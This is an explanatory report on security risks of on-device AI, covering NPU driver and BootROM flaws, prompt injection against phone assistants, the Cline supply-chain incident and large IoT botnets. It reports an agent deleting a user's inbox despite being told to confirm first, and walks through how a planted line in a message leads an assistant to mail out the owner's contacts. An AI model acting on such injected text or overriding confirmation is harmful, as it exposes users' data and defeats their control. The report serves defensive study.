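According to Danduri and Machiry, the affected makers acknowledged the research, which is publicly listed as CVE-2025-66425. That doesn't mean they have patched the flaw, and a patch may reduce speed. One of Danduri's proposals is for the driver to check every address before the NPU receives the commands, which might require makers to open up closed code. Another is for the accelerator to confirm with the main processor that a command may use a given region of memory. The paper's version of such a check, which runs on demand, slowed processing by about 15% in a simulator. Makers that took these shortcuts for speed may not welcome even that slowdown.

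### Flaws in the driver

Phones have a simpler, better-documented weakness in the NPU's driver. The driver runs with the kernel's privileges and accepts requests from apps, so a bug in it can give an app control of the kernel even if the NPU itself works correctly.

Researchers got past the operating system's protections on a Samsung phone through the driver for its AI chip, or neural processing unit (NPU), years before Samsung phones ran language models. In August 2020, Ben Hawkes of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported several flaws in the driver. His colleague Azad (2020) used one to read, change and run code in the kernel of a Galaxy S10. Samsung released a patch that November for phones still eligible for security updates. Other researchers broke the isolation of the NPU hardware itself, according to TASZK Security Labs' *Da Vinci Hits a Nerve*, which also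 describes an exploit for Huawei's NPU driver.

Five years later, researchers were still finding bugs in Samsung's driver. *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor*, a 2025 talk at the CODE BLUE conference, reports that ordinary apps can open the NPU on Samsung's Exynos chips directly. In a month, the speakers found 13 bugs in Exynos software, 10 of them in the part for the NPU. They picked Exynos partly because few people had published bugs in it and Samsung kept adding code.

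PCs have similar flaws, though some are minor. In February 2026, Intel (2026) released updates to fix a problem in NPU drivers that could let a user gain extra privileges or crash the system, and rated it medium. *CVE-2025-33030* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an Intel flaw disclosed the same day. That flaw is rated low because it needs local access and at most lets the attacker corrupt some data. The number of NPU driver flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless their severity is also given.

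### What NCC Group feared, and what researchers have found since

Google commissioned NCC Group's report in April and May 2024, when there was little published research on the security of AI chips in personal devices. NCC Group reviewed the existing research, most of it about graphics processors, and assumed that NPUs would have much the same problems. It worried about side channels that leak data, malicious code hidden in the graphics processor, and attacks that pass from the chip to the operating system through a faulty driver. It also warned that having many customers depend on the same product creates risks.

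The assumption that NPUs resemble graphics processors has held up fairly well. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-58409* describes a graphics-processor flaw, much like those in *Speed Kills*, that lets software without special privileges make the processor write to arbitrary pages of memory, including pages the kernel is using. The entry lists its severity as only 3.5 out of 10. In March 2026, Imagination Technologies, which designs graphics processors, disclosed a related flaw that let ordinary software write to memory it should only be able to read. The company fixed it with a driver update.

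More recently, NC State (2025) announced that its researchers had found a side-channel leak, GATEBLEED, in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions, an AI accelerator inside the main processor. This kind of accelerator has no separate driver to attack, but it can still leak information.

NCC Group recommended using an IOMMU, or something like it, to restrict which memory a graphics processor can reach. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, a later attack that got around an IOMMU and can give an attacker complete control of a computer through its graphics card. GPUBreach uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The flipped bits corrupt the card's page tables, which lets the attacker read and write all of the card's memory.

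The attack can then reach the main processor even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU has to let the card use certain buffers that belong to the driver. GPUBreach changes the contents of these buffers, which the driver trusts, and this triggers driver bugs that give the attacker control of the kernel (The Hacker News, 2026). The IOMMU doesn't block this because the card never accesses a forbidden page. The researchers also extracted secret cryptographic keys and made AI models less accurate. They attacked NVIDIA graphics cards, so GPUBreach doesn't show that a phone's NPU has the same weakness, but it does show that an IOMMU isn't enough protection when the driver trusts whatever the chip writes.

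NCC Group assumed that an attacker would need physical access to the device to target the chip first. None of these findings contradicts that, because the attacks all start from software already running on the device.

### Flaws that no update can fix

Driver flaws can be repaired, but a flaw in a chip's start-up code usually can't. When a device is switched on, the first program to run is the BootROM, which the factory builds into the silicon as read-only memory. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) explains that the BootROM checks the digital signature of the next program, which checks the one after that, and so on up to the operating system. An update can replace the later programs, but nobody can rewrite the BootROM once the chip has left the factory.

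In April 2026, the security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in the BootROM of seven series of Qualcomm chips. The flaw is in the recovery mode that repairers use to revive a dead device over USB. A mistake in how the BootROM checks the incoming repair program lets an attacker write any data to any memory address, and so run code before the operating system and its protections have started. Other Qualcomm chips may also have the flaw (Kaspersky, 2026).

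The flaw does not involve AI itself, but it matters here because the separation between apps, and any checks on an NPU, depend on a kernel that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who controls the start-up process can get in before that kernel loads. The seven series include modems and processors for cheap phones, and Kaspersky lists smart-home devices, bank terminals and car control units among the products that use them.

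The attack requires physical access, and Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), the formal advisory, rates it as highly complex. But someone who has already worked out how to do it needs only a few minutes with a cable. Kaspersky suggests this could happen at a repair shop, at a customs checkpoint or in the supply chain before the device is sold.

Sources differ on how long the attacker's code would last. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, says in a summary of Qualcomm's May bulletin that the flaw allows "deep firmware-level persistence", and gives it a severity of 6.9 out of 10. Kaspersky, whose researchers found the flaw, could not confirm that malicious code would survive a complete loss of power. An infected device can fake an ordinary restart, so a phone's owner would have to let the battery run completely flat to be sure it had lost power. The flaw in the BootROM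 would still remain. Qualcomm confirmed the flaw in April 2025 and promised that future chips would not have it.

Apple has the same difficulty with some older iPhones. In June 2026, the group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the BootROM of the A12 and A13 chips. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* that the attack exploits a fault in the USB hardware before iOS loads, and that the only remedy is a device with a newer chip. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that this attack also needs physical access.

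### What an attacker gains

Attacks through the NPU or its driver mostly make an existing compromise worse. A malicious app can normally reach only its own data and whatever the owner has given it permission to use. If it used such an attack to take control of the kernel, it could read other apps' messages and passwords, switch off security software and perhaps make itself very hard to remove. That control is very useful to someone spying on a particular person, but less useful to a criminal who only wants to send internet traffic through the device or use its processor, since an ordinary app can often do both.

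Access to memory also doesn't always lead to control of the kernel. *From graphics driver to root shell* (Pazukhin, 2026) describes four extra layers of protection on Samsung's Galaxy phones. If an attacker who can read and write any page of memory tries one of the simple ways to run code, the phone just crashes and restarts. But Pazukhin also analyses ways that real attackers have got around these layers, so the protections make an attack harder but not impossible.

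The BootROM flaws are even less practical for taking over many devices, because someone has to connect a cable to each one. But a business that handles devices in bulk, such as a refurbisher or a dishonest supplier, could tamper with thousands before their owners first switch them on.

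## What happens when an assistant on the device is tricked into acting?

A tricked assistant can do anything its owner has allowed it to do, such as sending mail, buying things or switching off an alarm. The attacker only has to get text containing instructions to the assistant, perhaps in a message, a product review or a calendar invitation, and hope that it follows them. This doesn't require a malicious app on the device, as attacks through the AI chip usually do. Success rates in published tests run from under 1% to about 85%, depending heavily on how well the text fits the assistant's task.

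### From text to action

A language model only produces text, so developers turn it into an assistant by adding an ordinary program that carries out what the model writes. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for an assistant that operates an Android phone. At each step, the model receives the user's goal and a screenshot. It writes a short thought and then one action, such as tapping at certain coordinates, typing some words or calling a named tool. The program carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot.

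The model chooses a tool by its description. Many assistants get tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the assistant loads every tool's description into the model's input. A hidden instruction in one description can therefore change what the model does even if it never calls that tool.

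Suppose an owner lets an assistant read messages and contacts and send mail. The owner asks it to summarise the day's messages, which include a delivery notice from a stranger. One line of the notice is an instruction for the assistant to send the contact list to an outside address.

1. The program assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the owner's request and the messages. The model receives all of this as a single run of tokens.
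2. Training has made the model follow instructions, and nothing in the input reliably separates the owner's from the stranger's. The model may ignore the line. If it doesn't, it writes a call to the contacts tool.
3. The program makes the call. The owner has let this app read contacts, so the operating system allows it, and the contacts become part of the model's input.
4. The model writes a call to the mail tool, with the contacts as the text and the outside address as the recipient. The mail leaves from the owner's own account.
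5. The model writes the summary, and the owner reads that a parcel is on its way.

The operating system has worked as designed throughout the attack. The assistant is a confused deputy, like an AI chip that uses its memory access on behalf of a malicious app, but a sentence is enough to misdirect the assistant.

The owner may well notice nothing. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection across many models, found that GPT-5 followed the attacker in 26.3% of attacked runs and finished the user's task in 94.3%. In at least three quarters of the successful attacks, therefore, it must also have finished the user's task.

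The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination in this example the "lethal trifecta". It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out (Krebs on Security, 2026). If any one of these were missing, this theft would fail, but an assistant that can't send anything out might still be tricked into deleting the contacts.

### How often the trick works

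Chen and colleagues set assistants 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps on simulated phones. The user's request was always harmless. The researchers planted an instruction where the assistant would come across it, such as in a text message, a web page, a social media post, a saved file or a tool's output. They tested four general models, including Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two that specialise in operating screens. An attack counted as successful if the assistant carried it out fully or in part:

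success rate = (full + partial) / (all tasks − tasks where the assistant never reached the text)

Among runs that reached the planted text, attacks succeeded 66.9% of the time against Gemini-3-Pro (76 + 11 of 142 − 12 tasks), the highest rate of the six models. The lowest was 40.4%, against MAI-UI-8B, a specialised model with eight billion weights. MAI-UI-8B failed to reach the text in 53 tasks, often because it had made a mistake earlier. As a share of all 142 tasks, attacks succeeded 61% of the time against Gemini-3-Pro and 25% against MAI-UI-8B. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller model's lower rate largely to its clumsiness. That can't be the whole explanation, because its 40.4% rate already excludes the runs that never reached the text.

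Instructions in mail and text messages worked well against all four general models, while those in tool outputs worked least well against every model. Some attacks seem to succeed by offering an easier alternative when the assistant is already having trouble with its task. The researchers found that most of the runs attackers diverted on Qwen3.5, a large model, would have failed even without the attack.

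In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only whether a model would choose a single wrong action. They altered 1,111 screenshots from ten popular apps, adding text in places where ordinary users can post, such as reviews and comments. Given one of these screenshots and a harmless goal, five models chose the attacker's action, such as adding a product to the basket, 23.0% to 30.2% of the time. The average was 43% for Amazon's screens and 20% for TikTok's. The attacks worked about equally well whether or not the text looked realistic, so a filter for odd-looking posts would help little.

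*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates, from 83 tests in 12 apps. Ready-made text succeeded 6.8% and 8.0% of the time against two assistants built on Gemini-3.1-Pro, and 34.5% of the time against GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model small enough to run on a device. Text tailored to each task succeeded about 85% of the time against all three. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers' program could watch the assistant at work and revise the text over up to 15 attempts, and 39 of the tests used a fake dialog box in a doctored app rather than ordinary content.

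These figures don't measure how likely a given phone is to fall victim, because the researchers planted the text themselves. Such text is mostly cruder on the open web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some other sources, and found about 15,300 hidden instructions for AI systems. The most common kind was to return random numbers, which would annoy a company that copies web pages in bulk but wouldn't lead to theft. The team then had 13 models summarise pages containing hidden instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the input kept more of the page's structure.

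### The Cline incident

In February 2026, a chain of events that included a prompt injection put an AI agent on the computers of people who used Cline, an AI coding assistant, and hadn't asked for the agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers had set up an automated job in December in which Anthropic's model Claude read problem reports filed on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Claude could run commands in this job, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, so an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and have Claude run code.

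The job had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with another job that released new versions every night. An attacker could plant files in the cache to also run code in the release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the job within 30 minutes. But while replacing the credentials, the developers deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one working. On 17 February, somebody used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage mail, files and chats. This version was available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News (2026).

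*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test of the flaw and used it before he published his account. The security firm grith.ai, cited by Krebs on Security, dates the malicious report to 28 January. Nobody has established who did it or why.

Krebs on Security describes thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw that had full access. But downloads may overstate the number of computers affected. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Cline found no malicious code or stolen data.

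The assistant tricked by the injection ran on GitHub's servers, and users' computers received OpenClaw through an ordinary software update. We can therefore learn little from the incident about assistants on phones. It is still good evidence that one assistant with too much access can affect thousands of downloads. The attacker could have published something much more harmful in the same way.

### Where an attack can enter

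A home robot or a security camera takes in much more than text. *Agentic Edge AI*, by Huq and Reyes of the security company Trend Micro, divides such a device into five layers and lists possible attacks on each. The table gives one of their examples per layer.

| Layer | What it does | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns signals from cameras, microphones and other sensors into data | Ultrasonic sound, which people can't hear, carries a voice command |
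| Reasoning | Interprets the data on the device and decides what to do | Stickers on a stop sign make the model misread it |
| Action | Moves motors or sends commands to other systems | Someone with stolen credentials steers a robot |
| Learning | Adapts the model to new data | Rogue devices send false data to a model that many devices train together |
| Cloud link | Does heavy analysis and supplies new models | A hijacked update channel sends altered weights to thousands of devices |

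Huq and Reyes don't estimate how likely any of these attacks is. They don't list prompt injection by name, and the closest attack they list is the ultrasonic command. In their scheme, an injected instruction would enter through perception, take effect in reasoning and cause damage through action.

A hidden instruction could also stay on the device. Some assistants keep notes about their owner or past tasks, and an instruction that gets into those notes can take effect weeks later. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that neither deleting the email that carried it nor replacing the model would then help.

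### What is particular to devices

Models on devices are smaller than those in the cloud, and it would be natural to expect them to be easier to trick. The evidence is mixed:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, ready-made text | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B: 34.5% | Gemini-3.1-Pro: 6.8% |
| Jin and colleagues, tailored text | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B: 85.1% | Gemini-3.1-Pro: 85.1% |
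| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B: 28.9% | Qwen3-VL-32B: 23.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | MAI-UI-8B: 40.4% | Gemini-3-Pro: 66.9% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |

The large gap in the first row may partly come from the scoring. In some of the tests by Jin and colleagues, the attacker's aim was to stop the assistant from finishing its task, which a weak model often fails to do even without an attack. But the gap also appeared in the tests with fake dialog boxes, which measured only whether the assistant pressed "Accept". GUI-Owl did so 27.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% and 5.1% for the assistants built on Gemini. Small models do seem worse at ignoring crude attacks, though a larger size offers little protection against carefully written ones.

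Flawed tests can also make small models look more vulnerable than they are. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a test in which 62.8% of attacks had appeared to succeed against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The test had planted one crude text in place of 38 others, and had counted the model's legitimate use of mail and databases as compromise. With these faults corrected, none of 43 attacks succeeded, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of them.

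A second difference is that no company monitors the model while it runs, and its filters can only be fixed through a system update. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that researchers got past Apple's input and output filters and made its on-device model produce text of their choosing in 76 of 100 trials. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple fixed the flaw in iOS and macOS 26.4, but people who haven't installed that version don't have the fix.

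RSAC warns that an attacker might have reached health data or family videos through apps that use the model. Its example is only a rude message to the user, and it saw no sign of the technique in a real attack.

An attacker can also practice on their own copy of a local model. They could revise a text over many attempts, as Jin and colleagues did, and no operator would have a record of it. To do the same with a cloud assistant, they would at least need an account.

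Access to sensors and controls matters a great deal in a robot or a car, but a model can have that access without running on the device. In the phone studies, Gemini ran in the cloud while the taps happened on the phone. A local model may even be safer, because it can't send anything out if it has no network connection.

On-device and cloud models have the same basic weakness, since both receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Across the models that *INFUSE* tested, attackers succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer.

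### A check outside the model

Telling the assistant to be careful is an unreliable defence, because the instruction is only more text in the model's input and can't block an action. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway, with no attacker involved. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

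Warnings help somewhat. When Chen and colleagues added one about untrusted content, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5 fell from 51.6% to 37.0%. Much of the improvement came from tasks in which the assistant resisted the attack but didn't finish the user's job. The number of these rose from 2 to 20.

A stronger approach is to put the check outside the model. The model can still write any call, but a separate program checks the call against a set of rules before it runs. In the delivery notice example, the owner asked only for a summary, so the rules for that task could allow reading messages and nothing else. The program would then block the calls to contacts and mail, however persuasive the stranger's text was. It would also catch mistakes made without an attacker, such as when a small model in a home test issued a call to a light that wasn't on its list. Matsuoka counts such checks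 among the most reliable controls, because the damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do as well as on the model.

These checks miss attacks that stay within the rules. If the owner asks the assistant to answer the stranger's message, it needs permission to write to the stranger, and a hidden instruction could make it include something private in the reply. The assistant can also be tricked into giving a false summary without making a forbidden call. Checking commands doesn't help when sensor readings are false either, because a robot may respond to them by sending its motors a permitted command and hit something.

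Assistants that operate the screen are especially hard to check. A call to a mail tool includes the recipient, but a tap is just a pair of coordinates, so the checking program has to work out what the button at that spot would do. That may require another model, which an attacker could also fool.

In the one direct test in the phone studies, Chen and colleagues combined their warning with a scanner for suspicious text and a check, before each action, for unauthorised recipients, risky operations and steps beyond the task. Attacks on Qwen3.5 still succeeded 35.7% of the time, barely less than with the warning alone. Many of the planted instructions looked like a normal part of the task, so the scanner had little to detect. The researchers acknowledge that strict tool permissions or mandatory user confirmation might work better, but they didn't test either.

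Strict permissions can also make an assistant refuse legitimate requests. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a gate that gave Llama 3.1 8B only the tools it seemed to need raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 16.7%, mostly by blocking harmless tasks that required several tools. Asking the owner to approve each doubtful action avoids some of these refusals. But an owner who gets twenty approval requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and unlocking doors.

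The check also has to be somewhere the assistant can't change it. OpenClaw can run programs on its owner's computer, so a successful injection might let an attacker change or delete rules kept in an ordinary file there. For machines that move, Huq and Reyes recommend building limits on speed and direction into the firmware that controls the motors, where the limits hold even if an attacker has taken over all the software above it.

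## How are home devices and phones already captured in large numbers?

Criminals control millions of home devices, many of them cheap Android TV boxes, often without having to break in. Some boxes leave the factory with the criminals' software installed, and others accept commands from anyone on the same home network. Criminals usually gain use of phones through an app that relays other people's traffic in the background.

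Mirai made botnets of home devices famous in 2016. It spread among cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 factory usernames and passwords. One day that October, Mirai devices flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. This made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for much of the day. One of Mirai's creators had already published its code, and criminals have been adapting it since.

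### How attackers get in

Attackers can still capture devices by guessing passwords. TuxBot, a newer botnet program, tries 1,496 pairs of usernames and passwords. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that none of TuxBot's three systems for exploiting software flaws works, but it considers the password guessing a viable way to infect devices.

Attackers can use old flaws when nobody installs the fixes. Aisuru, a botnet that appeared in 2024, took over routers, cameras and video recorders through factory settings and out-of-date software. An early sample of the related botnet Kimwolf, from September 2025, contained a file that Unit 42 thinks was named after Dirty COW, a Linux flaw fixed in 2016.

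Many devices infected with BadBox 2.0 were compromised before their owners opened the package. *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (Abel, Agnese and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the backdoor reached TV boxes, tablets, projectors and other cheap Android devices. Some devices came with it installed, and others downloaded it from the criminals' server when first switched on. The rest were infected when owners installed one of more than 200 doctored apps from unofficial app stores. The researchers, from the company HUMAN Security, also found a server with separate versions of the backdoor for particular device models and types of app. An infected screen-casting app still cast the screen, so the owner had little reason to suspect it.

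Attackers can also take over a channel that the maker uses to manage devices after sale. In *The Fuyao Enterprise*, Falé describes a backdoor that the factory left in H96 TV boxes for remote management. The boxes regularly contacted a web domain whose registration had expired. Anyone who registered the domain could have installed software with full privileges on more than 400,000 devices. Falé's team at the security company Bitsight registered it first. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Hackers infecting Android car systems to build proxy botnet* that criminals have since abused a legitimate update app in car head units.

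Kimwolf mostly spread through Android Debug Bridge, a tool engineers use to configure devices during manufacture. Makers are supposed to switch it off before sale. A TV box that still has it on accepts commands without a password. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in January that Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, bought several of the TV boxes most common in Kimwolf and found the tool switched on in nearly all of them.

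A home router normally keeps strangers on the internet from reaching the devices behind it. Kimwolf's operators bypassed this protection by renting residential proxies, which run on devices already inside the home network. Proxy companies usually block requests to home network addresses, but Brundage found that many services let a request through if it used a domain name that resolved to one of those addresses. The attackers could then install malware on the proxy device or on anything else in the home with debugging left open.

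Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that 67% of the Android devices it examined in IPIDEA, a very large proxy network, accepted commands without authentication. The Kimwolf botnet typically infected a vulnerable device within minutes after it joined the network.

Phones matter partly because people carry them between homes. KrebsOnSecurity gives the example of a guest whose phone has an app with hidden proxy software. When the guest joins the Wi-Fi, the home's internet connection becomes available for rent, and attackers use the phone to get into the home network. By the time the guest leaves, the host's digital photo frame and TV box are both part of the Kimwolf botnet.

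The hidden software is usually a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component that developers add to their apps. *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Google's researchers call these kits the key to any residential proxy network. Some networks ask users for consent through an opt-in screen. *Free Apps Are Turning Smart TVs Into Web-Scraping Proxies for AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how one of these, Bright Data, uses phones and televisions to collect web pages for a data business that it markets heavily to AI companies. Because users agree to this, it isn't a botnet, even if some tap "accept" without much thought.

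### Why cheap TV boxes keep turning up

Synthient found that about two-thirds of Kimwolf infections were on Android TV boxes. These boxes sell for $40 to $400 under dozens of obscure names, often with a promise of free films and sport. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the boxes and photo frames rely on a handful of circuit boards with no discernible security, so an attack that works on one brand is likely to work on many others.

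Security fixes are scarce. Falé publishes a record from one H96 box with firmware that seems to date from 2023 but security patches from 2021. The boxes in BadBox 2.0 run the free, open-source version of Android and aren't certified by Google, so they also lack Play Protect, the malware scanner that comes with certified phones.

A TV box also tends to stay plugged in when nobody is using it, and few people would know how to inspect its traffic. Some owners switch their boxes off at night or on holiday, according to the Chinese security company XLab, but an attacker with two million boxes can do without some of them for a few hours.

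The owner also has little incentive to act, because the device still plays films and most of the harm falls on advertisers and the websites under attack. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Amazon, Best Buy and Newegg were still selling hundreds of similar models, despite repeated warnings from the FBI.

### Keeping and commanding the devices

Once inside a device, the malware has to survive restarts, avoid detection and receive commands. BadBox 2.0's backdoor installs two files. One stops the backdoor from being removed, and the other fetches new modules from a command server, the computer from which the operators control the botnet. The operators can therefore give an advertising bot a different task without infecting the device again. One of the four groups behind BadBox 2.0, which HUMAN Security calls MoYu, sorted its devices into 20 "channels" and could send different software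 to each.

In Fuyao, the botnet that Falé discovered on H96 boxes, a box first contacts a fixed internet address, then opens a lasting connection to a command server. The server checks whether the box is ready and takes its location into account before giving it work. Staff build the jobs by dragging blocks together in a version of Blockly, a Google tool that helps children learn to program. In a comment Falé found, a developer said this greatly reduced the company's costs because only a few people needed advanced skills.

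The command server is the weak point of most botnets, because the authorities can cut off all the devices that depend on it by seizing its domain name. After two such disruptions in December 2025, Kimwolf's developers changed how devices find the server. In the version that Unit 42 analysed, an infected box looks up the server's address in a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record kept on many computers. Ordinary domain registrars can't hand over names stored there to the authorities. If the lookup fails, the box tries a hidden server on the anonymity network Tor.

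### How the operators make money

The simplest product is residential proxy access, which is valuable because websites often block traffic from data centres. MoYu charged $13.64 for 5 gigabytes, or about $2.73 a gigabyte. Synthient quotes Kimwolf's lowest price as "0.20 cents per GB", which may mean 20 cents, and its price for unlimited use as $1,400 a month. Customers include ticket touts, companies that copy web pages in bulk, and criminals testing stolen passwords.

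Kimwolf's operators also earned money by installing other companies' software. In December 2025, Synthient saw them put a commercial proxy kit called Byteconnect on captured devices. When Synthient's researchers connected to the same service, they received a large number of attempts to log into email servers and popular websites with stolen passwords.

In advertising fraud, criminals own websites and use captured devices as the visitors. Advertisers pay them for each click or each thousand views. BadBox 2.0 loaded game sites in hidden browser windows, where a new advertisement appeared every few seconds. Fuyao's operators fill their sites with articles that appear to be AI-generated, and disguise the TV boxes as Samsung, Huawei and other phones because clicks from phones earn more.

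Falé estimates Fuyao's income by assuming that each box makes ten clicks a day at 10 cents each, plus 25 cents from views:

10 × $0.10 + $0.25 = $1.25 per box per day

For 38,000 boxes, that comes to $47,500 a day. He calls the estimate conservative, but the number of clicks and the prices are assumptions, and he accepts that advertising networks might reject 30 to 40% of the traffic.

Many Fuyao boxes relay proxy traffic when the television is on and wait for advertising tasks when it is off. At least one in six appeared in Bitsight's records of residential proxies on a single day, and one in four over a week.

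The most noticeable use of captured devices is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which operators order many devices to send data to one target until it can't answer its real users. The operators launch attacks themselves, sometimes to extort money, or sell access to other criminals. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the largest attacks from four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, at about 30 terabits per second. Two million devices could produce that much traffic if each sent 15 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle.

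The same department counts more than 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru and 25,000 from Kimwolf. But in October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that even Aisuru's operators had updated their malware to make devices easier to rent to proxy sellers. Proxy rental probably brings a steadier income, and a device that relays a little traffic is harder to notice than one that helps knock a website offline.

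### How large are the networks?

Correct counts of the same botnet can differ several-fold because some count IP addresses and others count devices. Internet providers often give a home a new address, so one TV box may appear under several addresses in a week. Synthient sees about 12 million addresses a week for Kimwolf but estimates that they belong to about 2 million devices, or about six addresses per device. XLab likewise warned that the 2.7 million addresses it had recorded did not mean 2.7 million devices. Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of devices, because two infected boxes in one home usually share an address.

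In 24 hours, Falé counted about 38,000 hardware addresses, the numbers that identify a device's network chip, among devices with Fuyao's apps. Counting these avoids the problem of changing internet addresses, but Fuyao gives boxes false identities, which could inflate the total. However, a one-day count misses devices that are switched off. The expired domain also reveals only some older models of one brand, so Falé thinks the whole network is probably larger. The network's operators advertise 120,000 "AI digital humans", which may be a disguised reference to captured boxes or just marketing.

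Estimates of BadBox 2.0's size differ by a factor of ten. Abel and colleagues put it at more than 1 million devices in January 2025. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), published in July, gives over 10 million. The botnet may have grown, or Google may have seen more of it or counted devices that were no longer active. Google doesn't explain its method. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) gives the same figure, but it relies on Google's complaint and supporting papers, so it isn't an independent count.

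| Network | Size | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BadBox | About 74,000 | HUMAN Security | Devices it observed and believed to be infected |
| BadBox 2.0 | More than 1 million | Abel and colleagues | Estimated infected devices, January 2025 |
| MoYu's share of BadBox 2.0 | More than 83,000 | Abel and colleagues | Devices under the group's control, from data on its own servers |
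| BadBox 2.0 | More than 10 million | Google | Compromised devices, method not given |
| Kimwolf | About 2 million | Synthient | Estimated infected devices, around the end of 2025 |
| Kimwolf | At least 1.8 million | XLab, cited by KrebsOnSecurity | Estimated infected devices, late 2025 |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad together | More than 3 million | U.S. Justice Department | Infected devices as of March 2026, method not given |
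| Fuyao | About 38,000 | Falé | Hardware addresses seen in one day |

The Justice Department gives no separate figure for Aisuru. It is also unclear how distinct the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets are. Unit 42 says the same operators run both. But KrebsOnSecurity concluded in January that different groups appeared to be behind them, and that it had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity.

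Adding these numbers together would count many devices twice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that another proxy network, NetNut, has at least 2 million devices, but it also found NetNut components made for BadBox 2.0. Proxy companies also resell each other's connections. Even so, the lower estimates for BadBox 2.0 and Kimwolf, which come from different research teams, are each in the millions or close to it.

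### What takedowns have achieved

Takedowns interrupt botnets and reduce their income, but they usually leave the devices as vulnerable as before. In December 2024, German authorities cut the first BadBox botnet off from its command servers. By then its operators had already moved to new servers, where HUMAN Security had found test versions of new backdoors in spring 2024.

In March 2025, HUMAN Security, Google and others announced a partial disruption of BadBox 2.0. Google closed the advertising accounts that the criminals used to collect money, which reduced the profits from every infected device. It also set Play Protect to block their apps, which protects certified phones but can't clean the uncertified boxes that made up the botnet. A court order that June required domain registries to transfer the botnet's domains to Google and allowed Google to ask hosting companies to cut off the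 botnet's servers. But the MoYu group was still active in August 2026, when Kaspersky attributed the malware in car head units to it.

Kimwolf recovered even faster. After one takedown, Brundage saw it grow from almost nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days by going back through IPIDEA's proxies. IPIDEA blocked that route on 28 December 2025. The block and Synthient's public warning slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, according to a March article by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), but other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices.

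In March 2026, the U.S. Justice Department seized domains and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, and authorities in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't include a count of the devices that escaped the operators' control. Unit 42 found the version with the blockchain lookup in February, before the seizure, so its analysis can't show whether that design survived.

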